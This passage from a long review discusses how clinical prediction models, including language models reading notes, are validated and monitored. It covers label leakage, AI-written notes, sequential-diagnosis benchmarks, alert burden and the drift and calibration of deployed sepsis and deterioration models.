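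Missing inputs may explain much of the apparent difference between hospitals. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) pretrained *PULSE-ICU*, an intensive care model, on 951 kinds of event in MIMIC-IV, but the outside datasets they used offered only 34 to 47. They therefore tested the model on Boston patients using only 72 core variables. It kept much of its accuracy without retraining, and training on 1% of the labelled stays, fewer than 600, recovered a good part of the loss. It also improved substantially on outside data from Switzerland and the United States after a little fine-tuning. PULSE-ICU was built to adapt quickly with some local labels, whereas RAVEN had partial success with none.

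One way to handle incompatible codes is to write them out in words. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, turned coded events, not clinicians' notes, from seven public datasets into short strings of text. Four datasets were American, and the others came from the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. A language model translated the Dutch and German words into English.

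Training one text-based model on all seven datasets, rather than a separate model on each, raised the average AUROC from 0.776 to 0.788. A conventional model that used 48 variables matched by hand across the hospitals did slightly worse with pooled training, falling from 0.780 to 0.774. When models were moved from one dataset to another and fine-tuned on 10% of the new data, the text method did about as well as the hand-matched variables, so its advantage there was avoiding the work of matching them.

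In this pooled test, every hospital had supplied training data. The team also stopped training at the point that worked best for each hospital's validation patients, so the "single" model was in practice slightly different for each. The experiment shows that hospitals can benefit from sharing records across languages, but not how the model would do at an eighth hospital that had shared none.

### What to demand before a hospital uses a model

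Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue that recurring local validation should replace external validation, which researchers often treat as the standard a clinical model must meet. Under their proposal, every hospital tests the model on its own patients before use and repeats the test afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that a validation study describes one setting in one period, and that no prediction model is ever permanently validated, because patients, measurements and practice vary between places and change over time.

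The statistical case for local testing is strong, because more studies reduce uncertainty about a model's average performance but not the variation between hospitals. If a model's AUROC averages 0.75 across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between them, a hundred external validations would estimate that average very precisely, but the AUROC at the next hospital could still fall anywhere between about 0.67 and 0.83. The variation appears to be large in practice. ClinicLLM's AUROC ranged from 0.512 to 0.746 within one organisation, and the self-harm system succeeded at Latrobe but had lower precision at Sunshine.

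Defenders of external validation can reply that it catches models that rely on signs of the hospital instead of signs of the illness, as the X-ray network did, before many hospitals each spend money finding the same fault. If a developer reports separate scores from several outside hospitals, buyers can also see how much the model's performance varies between them, which local validation at one site can't show.

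The more practical objection is that a precise test needs many patients, which is hardest for small hospitals. For a readmission model with a true AUROC of 0.75 at a hospital where 5% of patients are readmitted, measuring the AUROC to within 0.02 either way takes about 800 readmissions, or 16,000 discharges. A hospital with 3,000 discharges a year would need more than five years to collect these, and its patients and notes would have changed by then. One year's 150 readmissions give a margin of nearly 0.05 either way, which is too wide to show a gradual decline.

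Testing or adapting a model at another hospital costs more in staff time than in computing. Hasheminasab and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on the Pakistani notes in about three hours or less per task on one graphics processor. A hospital can identify readmissions from its own admission records, but a test of concept extraction needs clinicians to mark notes by hand, as the six in Pakistan did. Coded-event models need somebody to map the hospital's codes to a common format, which Hur and colleagues point out takes clinicians, data managers and database engineers. Further pretraining gave Guo and colleagues their best results, but they acknowledge that some institutions may lack the resources for it.

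Some local checks need less data, however. The 150 readmissions that give only an imprecise AUROC are enough to show whether the model's overall level of risk is right to within about 16%, by comparing the predicted number of readmissions with the actual number. That is enough to detect a model that overestimates risk by half, and to reset the intercept and the threshold. A small hospital could therefore rely on outside studies, preferably at several similar hospitals, for evidence that the model ranks patients well, and use its own patients to check the level of risk. This would have worked at Sunshine, where the borrowed system ranked patients almost as well as a local one and mainly needed a new threshold. It would have failed in Chicago, where the model ranked patients poorly for intensive care and ventilation. A hospital whose patients or admission rules differ greatly from those in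 the outside studies therefore needs a larger local test or should not use the model.

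## Controlled experiments on what a fixed dataset hides

Tests on later years and at other hospitals change the patients but still give the model completed records, whereas a model in clinical use has only the information available at the time. To find out how much this matters, researchers change one feature of the records, or of how the model receives them, and hold the rest fixed.

### Billing codes from after the stay

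The clearest demonstration involves no text. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three conventional classifiers to predict death in hospital from MIMIC-IV, using only the diagnosis codes that coders had assigned after the same stay. The classifiers' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record.

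As expected, codes for brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. A superficial injury to the cornea was also among the 20 most important codes in one classifier. The team suspects that clinicians tend to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code would indicate a low risk of death.

MIMIC's documentation warns against using a stay's codes to predict events in that stay, but many researchers do. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies on MIMIC data, starting with the most cited from each year. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same stay, 37 used that stay's codes as inputs. The "present on admission" flag does not solve the problem, because coders also add it after discharge. The team advises developers to choose the moment of prediction first, then use only data that the record system had stored by then.

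### Discharge plans in surgical notes

Leaked information is harder to remove from notes than from a column of codes, because it may be only a few words in the middle of a sentence. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in notes on elective spine surgery at one academic hospital. The task was to predict which patients would go home the day after the operation. The same team's companion paper, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), reports that the dataset contains 1,956 operations, with 438 next-day discharges.

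The team first filtered the notes by time. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they dropped all notes from the day before discharge onwards. They then fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on the remaining notes without removing any words, so that it could learn any shortcuts in the text.

Next they applied SHAP, which estimates how much each word raised or lowered a prediction, to the training notes. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" raised predictions the most, although the surgeons had written all of those notes before the discharge. The team then masked words that were both in the top 1% by influence and on a list of discharge-related terms, and retrained the same model. In their example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", they replaced "tomorrow" with a blank.

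The table compares the two versions with a model that used no notes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT, notes as written | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| BioClinicalBERT, retrained on masked notes | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
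| Decision trees on coded data, no notes | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

After masking, the model gave fewer confident predictions of discharge and missed more of the patients who did go home. The test set had only 88 next-day discharges, so the 0.03 fall in AUROC could be due to chance.

The fall may also understate how much the leaking words helped the model. The team masked only the training notes, so the test notes still contained "discharge" and "dc". Even the masked example shows that the surgeon expects the patient to go home soon. The team also did not compare the model with one trained on notes with random words masked, a comparison it acknowledges would be needed to attribute the change to the discharge terms.

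As written, the time filter depends on the discharge date, which a live system would not know. It could include notes from the second or third day for a patient who stayed a week, and a mention of the third day after surgery would then reveal the answer. The companion paper also describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid this.

The team also combined the notes with coded data in decision-tree models. Before masking, one of these correctly predicted 51 of 70 next-day discharges, with 17 false alarms. After masking, it predicted no discharges at the 50% threshold, although its AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Cho and colleagues interpret this as extreme caution, which a lower threshold might correct, but a different mix of patients in the two tests could explain much of the change. In the test before masking, 22% of the patients went home the next day. In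 the test after masking, a model that predicted "no" for everyone was right 96% of the time, which implies that only about 4% did.

### Predictions that repeat the doctor's opinion

If the surgeon wrote "likely home tomorrow" before the moment of prediction, the phrase is not temporal leakage, because a model in live use would have it too. A model that relies on the phrase can help a manager who wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow, but the surgeon gains nothing from a prediction that repeats their own opinion.

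Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, propose a test for this. Researchers choose an observable sign that clinicians already suspect a problem, such as the first order for a blood culture, and score the model only on predictions made before it. They cite results for Epic's sepsis alert, which does not read notes. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning reduced it to 0.47, no better than guessing.

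An updated version fell far less in a similar test, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. A model therefore need not depend on clinicians' suspicions, but developers have to check each model. The fall only roughly measures that dependence, because dropping the later predictions also changes which patients are in the test and how many of them have the outcome.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* describes a way to keep later information out of a test on clinical notes. The team split the notes from each of 702 MIMIC-III admissions at a random moment before discharge. Using only the earlier notes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. In a separate step, it answered them from the later notes. On 500 held-out questions, a version of gpt-oss-120b that the team had adapted to the task had an AUROC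 of 0.80.

This design removes information from the future but leaves in the doctors' expectations. In the paper's made-up example, the earlier notes mention "concern that respiratory status may deteriorate", and the question is whether the patient will need a breathing tube. A high score on such questions doesn't show whether the model is forecasting the illness or summarising the doctors' worries.

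### Notes written by AI

MIMIC-III's notes predate language models that write clinical text. Hospitals now use AI tools to draft notes and summaries, so a model in use today also reads text that other models wrote.

Redundant text in records is an older problem, known as note bloat. Clinicians paste yesterday's note into today's and add a line, so the record grows but gains little information. In 2022, Jinghui Liu and co-workers showed that note bloat shifts the data and makes prediction models trained on notes less accurate. In 2026, another team proposed ways to find and cut the repeated text. Both studies used text written by humans.

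In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Anthony Nguyen and Taylan Gurgenci tested whether adding AI-written text to a patient's record affects a model's summaries differently from adding other text. For each of the 300 MIMIC-III admissions, a model read all the notes written before the discharge summary and wrote the section on the patient's course in hospital, which the team scored against the doctor's version. They then inserted notes of about 200 words at random points until the insertions made up between 5% and 50% of the record. The inserted text was an AI summary of the notes so far, a passage copied from earlier human notes, or generic template language. Within each admission, all three kinds of text had the same length and position, so any difference in score between them came from the kind of text.

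Inserting AI summaries into the record made later summaries slightly worse, while copied text and template language had little effect. For all seven models that the team tested as readers, when insertions made up a quarter of the record, ROUGE-L was 0.66 to 1.13 points lower with AI summaries than with copied text. ROUGE-L measures shared word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100. When insertions made up half the record, a language model judge rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied text. The effect is about half the size of the variation between repeated runs on one record, so it would not be noticeable in a single summary.

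To separate the effects of wording and content, the team had the AI rewrite the copied human notes in its own words while keeping the facts. These versions did no harm, so the damage came from the content of the AI summaries. Readers given AI summaries wrote longer accounts, with more claims that were missing from the doctor's version but barely more that contradicted it. The accounts were judged against the doctor's version, and some of the additional claims may have been true details that the doctor chose to leave out. Part of the loss in quality may therefore come from readers being less selective.

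The team also tested a subtler error. The generator model rewrote one passage of a note neutrally, then made a second version that differed only by adding a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record, worded as a possibility. The main reader model included this diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference could be due to chance. Across the five other readers the team scored, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for conditions that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do.

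Standard quality scores barely reflected this. Of 70 comparisons between summaries with and without a planted diagnosis, only two showed a detectable difference, and both differences were tiny. A hospital that monitored the average quality of its AI summaries would miss the problem.

The reader models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility. The team had told them to preserve the certainty expressed in the notes, so repeating a hedged diagnosis followed the instructions. This may be why the two models with the best accuracy ratings carried over the most planted diagnoses, and better readers would not fix an error that is already in the record.

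A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported by the record. Most of the rest were reasonable suspicions. Seven of the 14 had reached the later summary, and the clinician expected five of those to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. These counts can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because the team chose half the pairs from cases where the diagnosis had carried over to the later summary.

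The experiment has other limits. The AI text was simulated and the records were old. About 95% of the main generator's planted diagnoses used the official title of a billing code, which is not how doctors write. No AI summary drew on an earlier AI summary, so the experiment can't show whether errors build up over a long stay.

### Asking for tests one at a time

A completed patient record also contains the results of every test the doctors chose to order. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes how systems given the complete record can base a decision on evidence that became available only after the doctor had to decide. Researchers can prevent this by withholding each piece of information until the model requests it.

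Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models on the records of 2,400 Boston patients who had one of four abdominal illnesses, such as appendicitis. To remove the answers, the team dropped patients whose history named the disease, kept the findings from radiology reports but not the radiologist's conclusion, and blanked out any remaining mentions of the disease. In one version of the test the model received all the relevant results at once, while in the other it received only the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

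| Model | All results at once | Model requests results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

These models date from 2023, and some of their weaknesses were basic. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of abnormally low blood results as low, even when given the normal range. Its accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received only the laboratory results rather than all the information, and changing the order of the same information changed that accuracy by up to 18 points.

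Later benchmarks used a harder version of the same design. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) uses published case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One language model holds the full case and releases findings when the model under test makes a specific request. The score combines diagnostic accuracy with the cost of the tests it orders. These cases were published because they are unusual, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform on an ordinary shift.

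In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to ordinary patients, using 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from MIMIC-IV. The model starts with the triage record and the history, which another language model rewrote to remove anything the doctors learned later. It then orders tests at a stated price, receives the patient's real results, and decides when to stop. It must name the diagnosis in its own words. The 94 most common diagnoses cover half the visits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the answers on a five-point scale that the team had adjusted to match a physician's ratings.

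Wu and colleagues ran every model in two further conditions, one with no test results and one with all of them. If B is the score with no results, G the score when the model chooses its tests and A the score with everything, then

share of the available gain = (G − B) / (A − B)

For example, a model that scored 2.0 with no results, 3.0 with the tests it chose and 3.5 with the full record would have achieved two-thirds of the gain from the full record. Most of the ten models achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths. A test on complete files would therefore have overstated how well all ten could work up a patient, by an amount that varied between models.

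The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right on about half of the 400 visits used for scoring. The models missed between 24% and 45% of the 139 diagnoses that needed urgent treatment, such as heart attacks. In failed heart attack cases, they typically looked at only one result for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, although three were available and the change over time was the important sign. Some treated a normal troponin as ruling out anything serious and never ordered the scan that would have shown a clot in the lung. In 45% of the failed visits, the same model also failed when given the full record, so poor choice of tests explains only some of the failures.

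Four emergency physicians in China worked through 307 of the visits and scored 2.70, against 3.41 for the best model. The comparison is weak because they read machine-translated cases in an unfamiliar system and each saw different patients. All ten models had openly available weights, so the study gives no evidence about the strongest commercial models.

If a model orders a scan that the Boston doctors never ordered, the replayed record contains no result, but the system still charges for the scan. A sensible alternative plan therefore earns no credit. The missing result is also a clue, because it suggests that the doctors did not suspect what the scan would show.

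### Working inside a simulated record system

Other benchmarks test whether a model can do a doctor's computer work. *MedAgentBench* (2025) contains 300 tasks written by clinicians, set in a virtual record system with 100 patient profiles and a standard interface that commercial systems also use. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports in *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* that the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on about 70% of tasks. Most of the tasks are single steps, such as finding one blood result or placing one order.

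*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) builds longer tasks from 100 real cases in which a family doctor asked a Stanford specialist for advice. A model has to search the record, interpret what it finds, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 actions on average. Scripts check whether the record contains the right order at the right dose, and a language model grades the reasoning and the note. GPT-5.5 did best of 12 models, completing 46% of tasks.

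Liu and colleagues also ran every task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded all three times on 28% of tasks, once or twice on 29%, and never on about 43%. If every task had had the same 46% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have succeeded all three times on only about 10%, so it could do some tasks dependably. Running each task once doesn't show which of these groups it belongs to, which a hospital needs to know when deciding what to delegate.

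These scores come from models available in spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The simulation also leaves out patients' responses to treatment, so an order changes the record but not the patient's blood pressure or potassium. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses cases from MIMIC-IV and adds a simulated patient who gives ambiguous answers and a doctor who makes requests indirectly. Even the strongest models it tested were far from reliable, and the paper identifies interaction and coordination as the main obstacles.

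### One score per patient or a stream of alerts

NYUTron scored each patient once, when the doctor signed the discharge summary. A model that warns of deterioration has to score the same patient repeatedly, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. If each score of a healthy patient has a 3% chance of a false alarm, and errors are independent, the model will wrongly flag 19% of healthy patients at least once after seven scores and 42% after 18 (nine days at two scores a day). Successive scores for one patient are usually similar, so the real figures would be lower, but the false alarm rate per patient will still exceed the rate per score.

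Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, simulated this with models that use vital signs, laboratory values and basic patient details, not text. They trained the models at a hospital in Goyang, South Korea, and tested them there, at a hospital in Chuncheon and on intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV. The models scored patients who developed a kidney injury every 12 hours, from 72 hours before the injury until it occurred, using only the data available at the time of each score. They scored patients without an injury at matching times. The table shows two of the models, both trained on data up to the moment of injury. The last column gives the number of patients flagged for each true case at a threshold of 0.5.

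| Model | AUROC, Goyang | AUROC, Chuncheon | AUROC, Boston | Flagged per true case, repeated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked CNN (convolutional network) | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 17.6 to 564 |
| ITE-Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 1.5 to 2.4 |

A developer who looked only at the Goyang score would have chosen the convolutional network. In the simulation, that network flagged more than 98% of the patients who never had a kidney injury, whereas the transformer flagged between 7% and 8%.

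The contrast depends partly on the choice of threshold. Neither model's raw scores were well calibrated, and the convolutional network had fewer false alarms at higher thresholds. An ordinary external test would also have raised doubts about the convolutional network, since its AUROC in Chuncheon was almost ten points below the transformer's. The simulation adds the number of alerts staff would have to handle, which AUROC does not measure.

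The versions that Lee and colleagues trained to predict an injury 48 or 72 hours ahead were erratic under the simulation's repeated scoring, although a longer warning sounds more useful. The AUROC of one 72-hour model in Boston fell from 0.738 three days before the injury to 0.513 when it occurred. Versions trained on data up to the moment of injury improved steadily as it approached. For the transformer in Goyang, the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.958.

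The transformer's first alert came a median of 73 to 93 hours before the injury, depending on the hospital. Some of that lead time is probably luck, because the model was much worse at ranking patients three days ahead, and frequent scoring gives it many chances to flag someone who later becomes ill. The study also left out patients whose injury came early in their stay, since it required at least 96 hours in hospital for anyone with an injury. The simulation counts back from a known injury date, so it covers only part of each stay, whereas a live system would keep scoring, and sometimes alerting, until the patient went home.

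## Monitoring models that run on live records

Monitoring means tracking a model's inputs, outputs and accuracy on live records, either during a silent deployment or after clinicians begin to see the results. A hospital has to judge a live model while patients' outcomes are still unknown, whereas a simulation can count back from the date of a kidney injury that has already happened. Monitoring can show that a model is losing accuracy, but not whether patients do better because of the model. NYUTron's live run was a test of this kind, but four months is too short to show a slow decline.

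### Three months of cancer notes

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. In up to 40% of patients they also cause side effects, such as inflammation of the lungs, liver or heart muscle, which doctors often record only in free text. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches notes for six of these side effects. It prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, without fine-tuning, to identify whether the note describes a current or past episode of each one, grade its severity, and record whether the clinician attributed it to the drug and how certain they were. The model runs three times for presence and severity, and a further call resolves differences between the runs. Compared with a single run, this raised the F1 score for detecting current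 side effects from 0.78 to 0.92, at a cost of about two US cents a note.

The team developed the instructions on 26 notes, all from patients with lung inflammation, and measured those scores on 263 other past notes from Boston. From May to July 2025 they ran the system silently in the same health system. Each morning it read new notes on patients who had received the drugs in the past year, for a total of 884 notes. A research assistant labelled the notes for comparison, and an oncologist also labelled the first 102.

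The F1 score of 0.76 on the live notes is not directly comparable with 0.92, because it pools the labels for presence, blame and certainty across current and past episodes, whereas 0.92 covers only the presence of current ones. When the same kinds of label are compared, the system scored roughly 15 points lower on live notes. Its score for whether the clinician blamed the drug fell from 0.92–0.94 to 0.77, and its score for certainty fell from 0.93–0.94 to 0.80. Its severity grades matched the human reviewer's on only 62% of notes.

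Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in the records. The live notes came years after the development notes, used different templates, and covered a wider range of patients, side effects and writing styles. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test any of these causes separately.

Some of the fall may have occurred because side effects were rarer in the live notes. Suppose a system catches 90% of the notes that describe a side effect and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Its F1 score is 0.91 if a fifth of the notes describe one, but 0.76 if only 4% do, even with the same error rates. Researchers who choose notes for labelling often include many with the condition, whereas a live feed contains whatever staff wrote that day. The instructions may also have fitted the older notes too closely. Lung inflammation, the only condition the team used to develop them, tied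 for the best detection score on past notes (0.96) but had the worst pooled score on live ones (0.71).

In the project's last phase, 16 research coordinators and one research nurse, rather than clinicians treating patients, each labelled 20 past notes, half with the system's suggestions and half without. With suggestions, the median time per note fell from 7.1 to 4.0 minutes, and the share of notes with all six current severity grades right rose from 19.4% to 25.9%.

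On one set of notes, agreement between staff rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The accuracy of individual grades rose only from 80% to 84%, which could be chance. Staff may therefore have agreed largely because they accepted the same suggestions, a risk the team acknowledges. The notes also came from the older collection, on which the system performs better than it did in live use.

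### Four systems that nobody changed

A three-month study can reveal a gap between results on past and live notes, but not whether the gap keeps widening. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months after staff at a large Russian healthcare organisation began using them. The paper describes none of them as a language model. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours and System B predicts sepsis, both from vital signs, laboratory results, orders and staff documentation. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, using laboratory results and coded records. System D estimates the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days from scan measurements. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during the study.

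Each cell in the table gives the score at validation, then in the first six months of use, then in the period after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, intensive care transfer | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
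| D, outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have seen little wrong with Systems A and B for half a year, although their predicted risks were already too extreme. Kopanitsa presents this early loss of calibration as the general pattern, but System D fits it poorly. Of the four systems, D had the largest fall in AUROC and the smallest fall in calibration slope.

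Some of the gap seems to have opened as soon as the systems went live. Averaged over the four systems, the calibration slope was 0.08 below its validation value over the first three months, 0.11 below over the first six and 0.14 below over the first nine. An immediate drop of 0.05 followed by a steady loss of 0.02 a month would produce exactly these averages. Each average has a margin of error of 0.03 or 0.04, so the split between immediate and gradual loss is rough. An immediate drop would reflect a difference between the validation records and the live ones, since ageing can't cause a loss on the first day.

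### What System A's final figures mean

The effect on an individual patient depends on whether Kopanitsa estimated the slope and intercept together, which the paper does not state. If so, the recalibration formula for System A is

logit(observed risk) = −0.36 + 0.71 × logit(predicted risk)

A predicted risk of 80% then corresponds to a real risk of about 65%, and a predicted 50% to about 41%. Predictions of about 22% match the real risk, and lower predictions underestimate it, so a predicted 5% corresponds to about 8%. Only about 9% of System A's predictions preceded a transfer to intensive care, so most of its predictions were probably below 22%. The system would then overestimate the risk for the few patients with the highest predictions and underestimate it for most others.

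Statisticians often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope held at 1. In that case, −0.36 means that the predicted risks are too high overall, with odds about 1.4 times what they should be, and the two figures cannot be used together in the formula above. Suppose a ward reviews every patient with a predicted risk above 10%. If the intercept and slope were fitted jointly, a patient at that threshold has a real risk of about 13%, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If they were fitted separately, the overall overestimate is a reason to raise it. System A's calibration got worse in either case, but the hospital cannot tell from these figures which way to move its threshold.

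### Missing data, late data and patient mix

Kopanitsa also examined which changes in the records accompanied the loss of calibration. For System A, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The corresponding fall was 0.35 for late data and 0.18 for a change in outcome frequency. For a change in patient demographics it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. In Systems A and B, the inputs that were increasingly missing were mainly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending at prediction time, and forms that staff had not yet completed.

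The same pattern held when Kopanitsa pooled the systems and left out each one in turn. Measures of the data feed explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration slope, while measures of patient mix explained 5% to 7%. This makes sense for a model that relies on recent measurements, because if a nurse's observations reach the system two hours late, the model scores the patient as they were two hours ago.

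These are associations, and they rest on few data points. System A made 1.24 million predictions, but the analysis mainly uses monthly summaries, which gives 18 to 24 points per system. The confidence intervals look narrow for so few points. Missing data rose while calibration fell, and any two series that move steadily in opposite directions will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The pooled analysis adjusts for time, which reduces this problem.

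The systems may also have changed the outcomes they predicted. As in NYUTron's live run, a warning that leads staff to prevent the outcome counts as a false alarm. If this happens often, fewer high-risk patients have the outcome and the calibration slope falls, even though the system is working as intended. Systems A and B, which send patients to staff for review or raise alerts, lost the most calibration. Kopanitsa discusses this feedback but does not model it.

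The study has one author and covers one organisation. Because the systems are anonymous, outsiders can't check the results against another hospital that uses the same products. The study also excluded any system that its owners had retrained or given a new threshold, so its figures show only how models perform without such maintenance.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known evaluation of a deployed clinical model concerns Epic's sepsis alert, which also does not read notes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the alert when University of Michigan researchers published their results in 2021. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 with sepsis.

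Karandeep Singh, who worked on the evaluation, explains the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing, which varies between hospitals, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to recognise sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after the clinician had intervened.

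*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, shows how much the result depends on that cut-off. It scored the model on 77,582 stays, and the AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge. Yang and colleagues cite this study as their example of an AUROC that drops to the level of guessing once researchers leave out predictions made after the first sign of treatment. Recall at the hospital's alert threshold was 79% with every score, 38% with only the scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 20% with only those before the first sign of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. A hospital therefore has to settle the cut-off before it starts monitoring, because the choice can make the same model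 look excellent or useless.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, using live scores from just after its launch. The old version kept running silently, so the team could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84.

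The same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If staff had checked every score above the threshold, they would have had to look at 21 to 35 scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. The results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

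Staff saw the new version's alerts during the study, which complicates the comparison. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompts these steps can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the launch, which suggests that the effect was small. Any such effect would have made the new version look better, because staff no longer saw the old version's alerts. The definition of sepsis may also have favoured the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, the definition Wong and colleagues used to judge it.

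The second version of the sepsis model ran silently at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, so its alerts could not influence outcomes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 31,951 stays from late 2024 in two ways. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the score at each hour by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours gave an average AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, which hospitals do to spare staff, lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53. Many early alerts were false, and they muted later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

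The hourly figure is the harsher test, but not necessarily the correct one, because most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival and the later hours contain few cases. The patient-level method used only scores from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but scores from the whole stay for everyone else, so the two groups had different amounts of time to reach a high score. Tuttle and colleagues also tested the general version of the model without retraining it on Tufts records, and retraining would probably have improved it.

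Organisations have been slow to replace the original model. According to Epic, more than 100 were still using it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### Signals at once and signals that wait

Sepsis labels take days to finalise, and a running model can do harm in the meantime. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of ways to detect failing models, divides monitoring by whether outcomes are available. If they are, a hospital can check whether the model's score has fallen below its validation score by more than an agreed margin. Otherwise, it can only compare the distribution of recent inputs or outputs with an earlier period and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

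The table shows how long a hospital has to wait for each kind of signal. The waiting times for Systems A, B and C come from Kopanitsa's study.

| Signal | When it is available |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs, late data, number of predictions | When the model runs |
| Spread of predicted risks, share of patients flagged | The same day |
| Whether staff acknowledge or override alerts | Minutes to hours |
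| Transfer to intensive care (System A) | 1 to 3 days |
| Diagnosis of sepsis (System B) | 3 to 14 days |
| Confirmed outpatient diagnosis (System C) | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Readmission within 30 days | 30 days or more |

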